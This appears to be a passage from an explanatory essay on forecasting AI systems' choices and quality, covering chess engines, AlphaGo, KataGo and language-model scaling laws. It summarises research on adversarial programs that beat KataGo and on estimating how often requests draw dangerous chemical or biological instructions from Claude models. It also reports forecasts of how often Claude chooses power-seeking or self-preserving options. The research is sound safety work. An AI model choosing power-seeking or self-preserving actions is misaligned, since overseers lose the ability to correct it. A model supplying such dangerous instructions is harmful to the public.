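The American magazine *Chess Life* has a column called "Solitaire Chess", in which readers cover up the record of a game and try to guess one side's moves. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2015) gives an example of the scoring. A reader might earn six points for finding a certain rook move, four for a quiet pawn move and one for a premature knight attack. The partial credit is for moves that differ from the one in the game but are nearly as good. A total of about 150 is worthy of a grandmaster, and about 80 is typical of a good club player. Readers with high scores are good at exact prediction because they are good at chess, as we would expect from the copying argument.

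Chess and Go players keep complete records of moves and results, so researchers can measure both kinds of prediction on the same games.

### How often people choose an engine's move

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has spent years comparing people's moves with those of chess engines. Regan and Haworth (2011) set out to rate players by the quality of their decisions, as a strong program judges them, instead of by their results. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, describe a player with two numbers. A player with a low *sensitivity* number, s, notices small differences between moves, and one with a high *consistency* number, c, rarely plays a bad move. If p₀ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's first move, the probability of another move is

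p = p₀^a, where a = e^((δ/s)^c)

and δ is how much worse the engine thinks that move is, in pawns, scaled down when one side is already well ahead. (The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, which would make worse moves more likely than better ones.)

Suppose a level position has two sensible moves, one of them worse by 0.65 of a pawn. Using the values that Regan and colleagues fitted to players at each rating, the probability of choosing the better move is 86% for a player rated 2700 and 76% for one rated 1600. The two players would usually make the same move in this position, even though, by the Elo formula, the stronger should score more than 99% against the weaker.

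Outside openings they have memorized, the best human players choose a chess engine's top choice 50% to 60% of the time. Many positions have several almost equally good moves, which lowers this rate. A grandmaster who predicts that the engine will play the move he would play himself is therefore wrong in four or five positions out of ten, and he will lose to the engine almost every time.

The World Chess Federation uses Regan's system to look for players who secretly consult an engine. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), the system estimates the probability that a player's move will match the engine's in each position, then compares the sum of these probabilities with the actual number of matches. Suppose an honest player has a 55% chance of a match in each of 200 positions. She should match about 110 times, with a standard deviation of 7. The usual threshold for suspicion is about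 four standard deviations above the expected total, or about 139 matches in this case. Regan can forecast her total fairly closely without knowing which moves she will match.

*Chess Signatures of Play* criticises the system for using only this total and ignoring which positions the player got right. Testing many people also produces false alarms. An honest player exceeds four standard deviations by luck about once in 30,000 tests, so an official who scans 100,000 performances should expect about three.

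A player who cheats may need only a few engine moves to score much better. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), engines of equal strength played each other, but one side could use a few moves from a stronger engine, following a rule for when to take the help. That side's average score was about 0.84 with three thresholds in the rule and 0.91 with four, whereas it would have been close to 0.5 without help. People would probably gain less, because they are worse than engines at turning an advantage into a win. The experiment makes the bound on missed moves look less artificial, because a handful of moves in a game can account for most of a large difference in results.

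It is also hard for a strong player to predict a weaker player's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested whether versions of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, would choose the moves that amateurs had played. A version rated about 2700 matched 40% of them, whether the amateurs were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, and no version matched more than 46%. To predict a weaker player, a forecaster needs to know which mistakes that player makes, and an engine trained only to win isn't trained to predict them.

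Regan and colleagues also make a quality prediction about a hypothetical perfect player. They find that a player's rating falls in a nearly straight line as the average error per move rises. Extending the line to zero error gives perfect play a rating of 3571. They check this by arguing that if a player rated 2800 could draw one game in 50 against a perfect opponent, he would score 0.01 per game, so the opponent's rating could not be much above 3600. This argument doesn't require knowing any perfect moves. The estimate of 3571 does depend on the program that judged the errors, Rybka 3, which is weaker than today's engines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the leading engine, Stockfish, had a rating of 3652 and Leela had 3444. Those ratings come from games between engines, so we can't compare them directly with the human scale.

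### A network that imitates Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained neural networks to predict Stockfish's judgements and then had the networks play. The experiment gives a match rate and a rating for the same player, so we can compare the two predictions.

The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained transformers, the design behind most language models, to take a position and one move and predict which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play a game, a network rates each legal move this way and picks the highest, without looking ahead at the opponent's replies.

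Ruoss and colleagues then measured how often each network chose Stockfish's top move in positions from 1,000 other games, and held a tournament to rate the players. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, had a rating of 2706.

| Size of network | Moves matched | Rating | Least error rate the bound allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 2007 | 1.9% | 35.8% |
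| 136 million parameters | 68.5% | 2224 | 1.5% | 31.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 69.4% | 2299 | 1.3% | 30.6% |

The fourth column applies the bound on missed moves to games of 40 moves. It uses the Elo formula to find how far the network's score would fall below Stockfish's against an opponent rated halfway between them, where the gap is greatest. For the largest network the gap is 0.53 points, so it must miss at least 0.53 moves per game. At its measured error rate, it misses about 12. For all three networks, the measured error rate is about 20 times the minimum, so the bound would be a very poor estimate of how many moves a designer will miss.

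Most of the excess probably comes from misses that do little or no harm to the player's position. Stockfish's first choice is sometimes almost arbitrary, because it had only 50 milliseconds for each move and its stored results made its evaluations slightly less accurate for the moves it evaluated first. When two moves are nearly equal, evaluating them in a different order might change which one it ranks first. The comparison in the table is also imperfect, because the match rates come from people's games on Lichess rather than from the positions the networks reached in the tournament.

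The largest network predicts 69% of Stockfish's moves, but by the Elo formula it should score only about 9% against Stockfish. An observer who can predict 69% of a system's choices may therefore not understand the choices that matter.

Another experiment shows that a network's playing strength depends heavily on which moves it misses. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network to predict Stockfish's best move directly and another to estimate the value of the position after each move. The first matched Stockfish in 56.7% of positions and the second in 58.5%, but the second was 257 rating points stronger, giving it an expected score of 81% against the first. The first network had learned nothing about the moves Stockfish rejected, so it could not distinguish a slightly worse move from one that lost the game, and its errors were presumably more serious.

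### Good moves that don't win, and a rating that depends on the opponents

The network in the imitation experiment can also fail to win from an overwhelmingly good position. Many moves in such a position fall into the top range of estimates, so the network can't rank them. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a line that took five. Because it keeps no record of its plan from one move to the next, it may switch plans repeatedly and end up with a draw, even if each move meets the criterion of keeping a winning position. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had estimates above 99%.

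Their largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 when it played mostly other programs. This 596-point difference is larger than the gap between the network and Stockfish in the tournament. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, which leaves the network more chances to make a mistake. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also take greater advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes. A forecaster who used the 2895 rating to predict results against programs would have greatly overestimated how well the network would do.

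These results are from early 2024, and the Leela project has built stronger networks that play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one of its designs, which aims for playing strength instead of imitation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the project's BT4 network, also from 2024, plays at grandmaster level without search and won all five games against a human rated above 2100. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) repeated the imitation approach with the newer Stockfish 17. Imitation helps a forecaster by suggesting a limit on playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues consider a network trained on Stockfish's judgements unlikely to become much better than Stockfish, whereas a network that learns by playing itself has no obvious limit short of perfect play.

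### Engines that have to work with a weak partner

If unpredictable moves are part of what makes an engine strong, making it easier to follow should make it somewhat weaker. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments relevant to this. The paper notes that people who copy an engine's recommended move often can't play the position that follows. An engine may choose a line that wins only if the next move is one a weaker player would never find.

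Researchers built two chess games in which each side is a team of one strong program and one weak one. The weak program was a version of Maia, which is trained to play as people do, that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult. In the other game, "hand and brain", the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak one (the hand) chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has explained that when he plays the brain, he often gives up the best move for one that suits his partner.

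One team's strong partner was a small version of Leela, and the other's was one of three programs designed to account for the weak player. The "expector" looks two moves ahead in the tag-team game, considers every possible outcome of the coin tosses, and picks the move with the best average result. The "tree" program searches ahead using only Maia's outputs. The "attuned" program is Leela with extra training on team games.

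All three beat Leela in both team games. The expector's team did best in the tag-team game, with 66.5% of the points, and the tree program did best as the brain, with about 60%. When the tag-team versions played Leela one-on-one at ordinary chess, the expector scored 14%, the attuned program 12.5% and the tree program 0.5%.

In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's. On average, each lowered its winning chances by 0.21 percentage points more. But its weak partner's moves lost 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner, which more than made up for this. The expector benefited both from helping its partner and from positions in which the opposing weak player was likely to make mistakes.

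This is only indirect evidence that predictability weakens play. Hamade and colleagues tested whether a weak partner could continue from the strong program's moves, not whether the partner could have predicted them. A move can surprise the partner and still leave a position that is easy to play. The tree program is weak at ordinary chess mainly because it relies on Maia's judgement, so it would be weak even if its moves were hard to follow. The attuned program is a fairer test because it began as Leela, but its extra training used a small set of games and may have harmed its play for reasons unrelated to predictability.

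The results show that the best program by one criterion can lose by another. Leela would beat the tree program in nearly every ordinary game, but a designer who relied on that to predict the winner when both had weak partners would have picked the wrong team.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A designer who can't predict a system might be able to learn from it until she can. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without any human games.

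The researchers looked for "concepts" in AlphaZero's neural network, meaning patterns in its internal activity that go with a particular kind of plan. For each concept, they searched for the simplest pattern that fitted the plan. They then discarded any concept that also appeared in human games or that they could not teach to another program. They used the remaining concepts to find chess puzzles, which were positions where AlphaZero's plan depended on the concept.

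In one of these positions, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried positions that used the same concepts. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves. With so few players, the study shows that such learning is possible but gives little evidence of how large the gain usually is. The concepts had also passed an earlier test of whether another program could learn them, so AlphaZero's other concepts may be harder to teach.

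The grandmasters became able to predict some moves exactly by learning to find those moves themselves, which also made them better players. This is consistent with the copying argument. Learning this way may be too slow for a designer who has to approve a system next month, and these grandmasters were among the best players in the world.

### Browne's endgame and the Deep Blue match

The oldest of these surprises comes from an endgame with only four pieces, king and queen against king and rook. Most players believed that the rook had to stay close to its king, or the queen would soon attack both at once and win the rook. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes how the computer scientist Ken Thompson worked out every position in this endgame by computer and found that the rook could often leave its king and hold out for up to 31 moves.

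In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed, studied the endgame, and tried again, this time capturing the rook on the 50th move. Thompson's table guaranteed the longest possible defence, though even a grandmaster couldn't foresee its moves. Such tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces and fill 140 terabytes, and the longest forced win in them takes 545 moves.

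The Deep Blue team had no such guarantee. It had to forecast the machine's strength from a small number of games against top players, the most relevant of which were from a 1996 match that Kasparov won 4–2. The team then built faster chips and improved how the machine evaluated positions. Others were confident that it would still lose. A Stanford history of computer chess quotes David Levy, a chess master who had followed the field since the 1960s, as saying he would stake his life on Kasparov beating any existing program.

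Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5. This was a historic result but weak evidence about which player was better. If the players had been equally strong and drew half their games on average, Deep Blue would still have had a 39% chance of winning the six-game match.

Deep Blue's team could name some of its moves in advance because they came from a library of openings that people had prepared. The knight sacrifice that won the sixth game was one of these. But the team could not have named the moves that Deep Blue found by searching. In the second game, it passed up a chance to win pawns and instead played a quiet move that restricted Kasparov's pieces. The move looked so human that Kasparov suspected someone had helped the machine. He later resigned, but analysts soon found that he could probably have drawn, so Deep Blue had probably given up a winning position.

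Deep Blue made another puzzling move near the end of the first game, when it moved a rook for no obvious purpose. Its position was already lost, and it resigned after Kasparov's reply. In Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says that a fault in the program kept it from settling on a move, so it picked one at random. Silver suggests that Kasparov took the move as a sign of very deep calculation and that this unsettled him for the rest of the match, but Kasparov has denied that the move affected him.

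If Campbell is right, Deep Blue played at random at least once in the match, as the imaginary opponent RandomBlue always does. A baffling move by Deep Blue is a bad sign for its opponent only if the program chose it in order to win, and Kasparov could not check whether it had.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. On the 37th move of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experienced players would hardly ever put one at that stage. Schut and colleagues note that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators. Some wondered at first whether it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and later analysis rated the move highly.

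One of AlphaGo's networks predicted human moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it correctly predicted the next move 57% of the time. After the game, the developers found that the network had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo used this network to decide which moves to examine first, but chose its move by searching ahead and comparing the likely results. The 1 in 10,000 figure was therefore a forecast of human play, and would have been a very poor forecast of AlphaGo's own move.

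In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move also had a probability of about 1 in 10,000, according to the same network. AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, reported that the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after its mistake on move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked senseless. Both players had earlier helped themselves with moves that almost nobody would have predicted, but these later surprises made AlphaGo's position worse.

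AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, based on the games AlphaGo had played the previous October against Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo won those games but did not seem strong enough to beat Lee. His judgement of them may well have been right, but DeepMind had kept training the program for five months. A forecaster who uses one version's results to predict how a later version will perform needs to know what has changed in between.

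### Go programs that lost to weaker opponents

By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than AlphaGo had been against Lee. Anyone could download one of them, KataGo, and its results against people suggested that an amateur had practically no chance of beating it. But Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat it reliably, which they described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

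Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary's first method depended on a technicality. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo's territory still contained stones that the scoring rules counted against KataGo. Go players objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people normally use.

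KataGo's losses to the next method cannot be excused in the same way. The adversary lets KataGo surround a group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe, keeps predicting an almost certain win, and does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games this way with KataGo set to play well above human level.

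The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversary is otherwise a poor Go player, and ordinary amateurs can beat it. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because each player has a single rating and the higher-rated player is always the favourite. People could learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without a computer's help during play.

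Bad luck can't explain this result. If KataGo were 1,000 points stronger than Pelrine, he should have scored about 0.3% against it, and 14 wins in 15 games would be almost impossible. The prediction failed because it was based on games against a different sort of opponent. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row, we can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 0.3% of its games, but only against opponents drawn from the same population. An adversary is instead found by searching through possible opponents for one that wins. This is the same kind of search as the factory engineer's, but for the worst case.

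Past results can therefore support a prediction about how well a system will play against typical opponents, but they are nearly useless for predicting how it will do against an opponent who can study it. Before 2022, a cautious forecaster could have confidently predicted that KataGo would win its next game against an amateur, but declined to predict what would happen if someone spent months training a program to beat it. She would have needed different evidence for that, such as a proof or a serious attempt to find a weakness.

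Such attempts continued after KataGo's developers tried to repair it by adding positions with rings of stones to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: training the program against one adversary after another, and replacing its network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the older design. Some of the defences worked against the original attack. But when the researchers trained new adversaries against the repaired programs, the adversaries won between 78% and 91% of their games, mostly with new versions of the same trick. A repaired program can improve its record by beating every known adversary and still lose to a new one trained against it.

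## How well developers forecast the quality of language models

KataGo's developers wrote the rules of Go into it, so the program can determine when a game is won. No language model contains a comparable written rule for good answers, such as one that defines an accurate legal summary. Developers first train the model to predict the next *token*, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and, often, problems whose answers a computer can check. These ratings and checks influence the finished model, which is a large set of numbers used to turn some text into more text.

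The engineer with 100 layouts could calculate her 99.4% from the way she ran the search. The developer of a language model instead has to measure how good some outputs are and extrapolate to others, often from small models to a large one that she hasn't built yet.

### Fitting a scaling law

The easiest thing to extrapolate is the *loss*, which is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

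L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, since no one can predict every word of a text.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If every further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.8 times as much as the one before, all the reductions add up to 0.40/(1 − 0.8) = 2.00. The loss can therefore never fall below 3.00 − 2.00 = 1.00, which is c. For a model trained with 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times as many as her largest model used, the law predicts a loss of 1 + 2 × 0.8⁶, or about 1.52.

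The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.29 instead of 2.28, the forecast would have been 1.61, a change of 0.08. Using more than three runs makes it less sensitive. The developer also has to train all the models in the same way, because a better training method would put the large model on a different curve.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss gives a developer very little information about any particular output. A loss of 1.52 means that the model will typically give the right token a probability of about 22%. The developer still doesn't know which tokens the model will predict poorly, or what it will write in answer to a question.

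### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI made two kinds of forecast about GPT-4, using smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. One was of the loss, which OpenAI forecast shortly after the main training run began, without using partial results from that run. It measured the loss on its own program code, which was not in the training data. The GPT-4 Technical Report describes the forecast as highly accurate and shows the final loss on the fitted curve, but it doesn't give a figure for the error. OpenAI also kept the model's size and computing power secret, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

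The other forecast was about HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the fraction of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) followed a power law, αC^(−k), where C is computing power. For example, if a small model's average is 2.0, its typical pass rate is e⁻², or about 14%. If the average falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing power, a thousandfold increase lowers it to 2.0 × 0.8³, or about 1.02, and raises the typical pass rate to about 36%.

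OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

The method can't handle a problem that a small model never solves, because the pass rate is then zero and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. This leaves out problems that only a large model can solve, which are probably the ones developers most want forecasts for.

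Extrapolation can also get the direction wrong. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, although anyone extending it would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly.

### From average error to particular tasks

People mostly want a language model to complete tasks, and a steady fall in loss can produce uneven improvement on a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time. At 80% per step it completes 11%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. A developer who had tested only the weaker models might conclude that the task was out of reach. Taking logarithms, as OpenAI did, removes this effect, because the logarithm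 of the task's success rate is ten times the logarithm of each step's.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks to see whether the score on each task, y, followed a simple curve, y = a × exp(cx) + b, where x is the model's error on a test text. Only 18 tasks (39%) fitted the curve closely. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely, or showed no trend.

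The choice of text used to measure loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions about a passage in a test called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to do better for a given loss on text from C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better for a given loss on computer code, even though the CoQA answers were the same in both comparisons.

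A trend may also appear in one laboratory's results but not in another's. Two research groups tested their models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday knowledge. One group's scores rose smoothly, while those of the other group, which offered fewer answer choices, rose and fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend only because its models had too narrow a range of losses.

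The BoolQ result suggests that some forecasts fail because of the forecaster's methods, and that better methods could fix this. Lourie and colleagues agree, and describe their result as a finding about current practice. Their data also come from only two projects, one of which used models with at most a billion parameters. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a large laboratory's forecasts succeed, but it is a good reason not to trust a scaling law for a task until someone has tested it on that task.

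The more recent *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews attempts to predict task performance and also finds mixed results, but it cites an encouraging one by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. When models are trained on the same data, their loss corresponds to their abilities, even if they differ in size and design. A developer can use this to predict that two such models with the same loss will be about equally good at a task. To predict how good a model with a lower loss will be, she still needs to know the curve that relates loss to performance on the task.

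### Predicting that an answer will be correct

If a model scores 80% on a mathematics test, a user can't tell from that average whether the model will solve her own problem. She needs a forecast for that particular problem. Predictable AI, a research programme whose proponents include Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo, studies whether someone can predict that an answer will be correct without predicting the answer itself.

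*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the aim with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average score of 62.5%. One does well on straight roads and badly on winding ones, so a passenger can look at a map and decide whether to get in. Another does well in clear weather and badly in fog. Two others fail in no pattern that is easy to describe. The first two are much more useful despite having the same average, because a passenger can keep to the conditions where they work, which the paper calls the *validity envelope*.

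The usual measure of such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − v)², where p is the forecast probability of success and v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. The score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. If a car succeeded on 62.5% of its trips, a forecaster who said 62.5% every time would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.234, while a forecaster who knew which trips would fail would score 0.

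A system's exact output can be easy to predict even when the quality of that output is hard to predict. Suppose a program labels every X-ray "healthy". Anyone can predict its output for every patient, but to predict which labels will be correct, they would have to diagnose the patients themselves. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar classifier to argue that simplifying a system doesn't necessarily make its successes more predictable.

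The paper also reports an experiment with GPT-3 on data wrangling, which means turning messy text into a standard format. Researchers trained an *assessor*, a small separate program that predicts from a description of the request whether GPT-3 will get it right. They then refused every request that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success, which avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

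Without the assessor, GPT-3 would answer about 552 of 1,000 requests correctly and 448 incorrectly. The assessor turns away about 206 of the failures and 8 of the successes, so the share of correct answers rises from 55.2% to 69.2%. However, it underestimates the chance of success for the requests it turns away, giving each less than 1% when about 4% of them would have succeeded.

GPT-3's own probabilities predicted whether it would be correct slightly better than the assessor did. For the largest version, they had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the assessor and about 0.21 for always forecasting the model's average accuracy. But the user has to run the model to get its probabilities, while the assessor needs only the request. Later training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-4's were much less well calibrated after it trained the model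 to fit people's preferences.

### Rating what a question demands

An assessor trained on one kind of request may be useless for another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to make forecasts that work across kinds of request by rating every question on the same 18 scales. The scales, which they wrote, run from 0 to 5 or more and measure what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe.

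In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The volume scale covers questions that are hard only because they are long, such as ten easy additions that all have to be right. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which separates multiple-choice questions from open ones.

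Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and gave the same questions to 15 language models, including GPT-4o. They could then describe each model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the second demand of 4 exceeds its ability of 2. To make their forecasts, the researchers trained an assessor for each model on the 19 numbers. The assessor works without the model's answer and doesn't need the correct one.

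They measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that the assessor gave a question the model got right a better chance of success than one it got wrong. A perfect assessor has an AUROC of 1. Someone who knows only the model's average score has to give every question the same chance, so their AUROC is 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual success rates.

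| Questions the assessor had to forecast | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The researchers also trained a language model to forecast success directly from the text of the question. On familiar tasks it did as well as the assessor that used the scales, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds on a laptop processor for the assessor.

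An AUROC of 0.75 on an unfamiliar benchmark means that the assessor ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. That is accurate enough for deciding which requests to send to a cheap model and which to a better one, but not for relying on a particular answer without checking it. The researchers expect better results from training questions that cover more combinations of demands. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions so that testing a model costs less.

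More accurate models are not always easier to forecast. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71%, but on familiar tasks the assessor's AUROC was 0.85 for o1 and 0.88 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think the set had too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. The comparison also depends on the measure. Someone who always forecast the model's average would get a better Brier score for o1 (0.13) than for GPT-4o (0.20) because o1 fails less often. By this measure, a model that was always right or always wrong would be perfectly predictable.

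### The worst answer among many

A model that gives a bad answer once in a million requests will give about a thousand bad answers in a billion. Testing a few hundred or a few thousand requests will usually miss a behaviour that rare. Even 1,000 requests without a bad answer can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 300 bad answers in 100,000 requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of the same test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure, even if no failure occurred. A language model normally chooses its tokens partly at random, so a request for dangerous instructions might produce a refusal 99,999 times and the instructions once. The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers. For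 one specific answer, they can calculate the probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Jones and colleagues' method uses only the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a request is. It then extends the line to the number of requests expected after release. They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

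If the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10^(−4.5), or about 1 in 30,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. The developer can therefore forecast how dangerous the worst request will be without knowing what it is.

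A release can be risky even if no single request is. If 500,000 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 39%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and versions of both from before the final stages of training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

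The average error was larger than one might expect from these figures, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that these errors made little practical difference. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten scores.

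In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from a third Claude model and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often Claude would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions when users set it up for different jobs. Their worst-case forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, though such answers may be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

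All these forecasts assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test. People who want dangerous information will change their requests when the first ones fail, much as the adversary that beat KataGo searched for positions it misjudged. The researchers did not test this. They also never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

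### Forecasting models that nobody has built yet

Outside forecasters have a harder job than developers because they have to guess what other people will build and how. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

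The score is imprecise because, as a reader's comment under the post points out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck may have contributed. But FRI will settle the question by the best score, so the median forecast for 2026 was wrong even if GPT-5.2 was lucky.

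FRI had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Forecasts in the later study varied a good deal around the median, however, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Someone who had relied on that quarter instead of the median expert would have been less surprised, but would have needed a reason to choose them beforehand.

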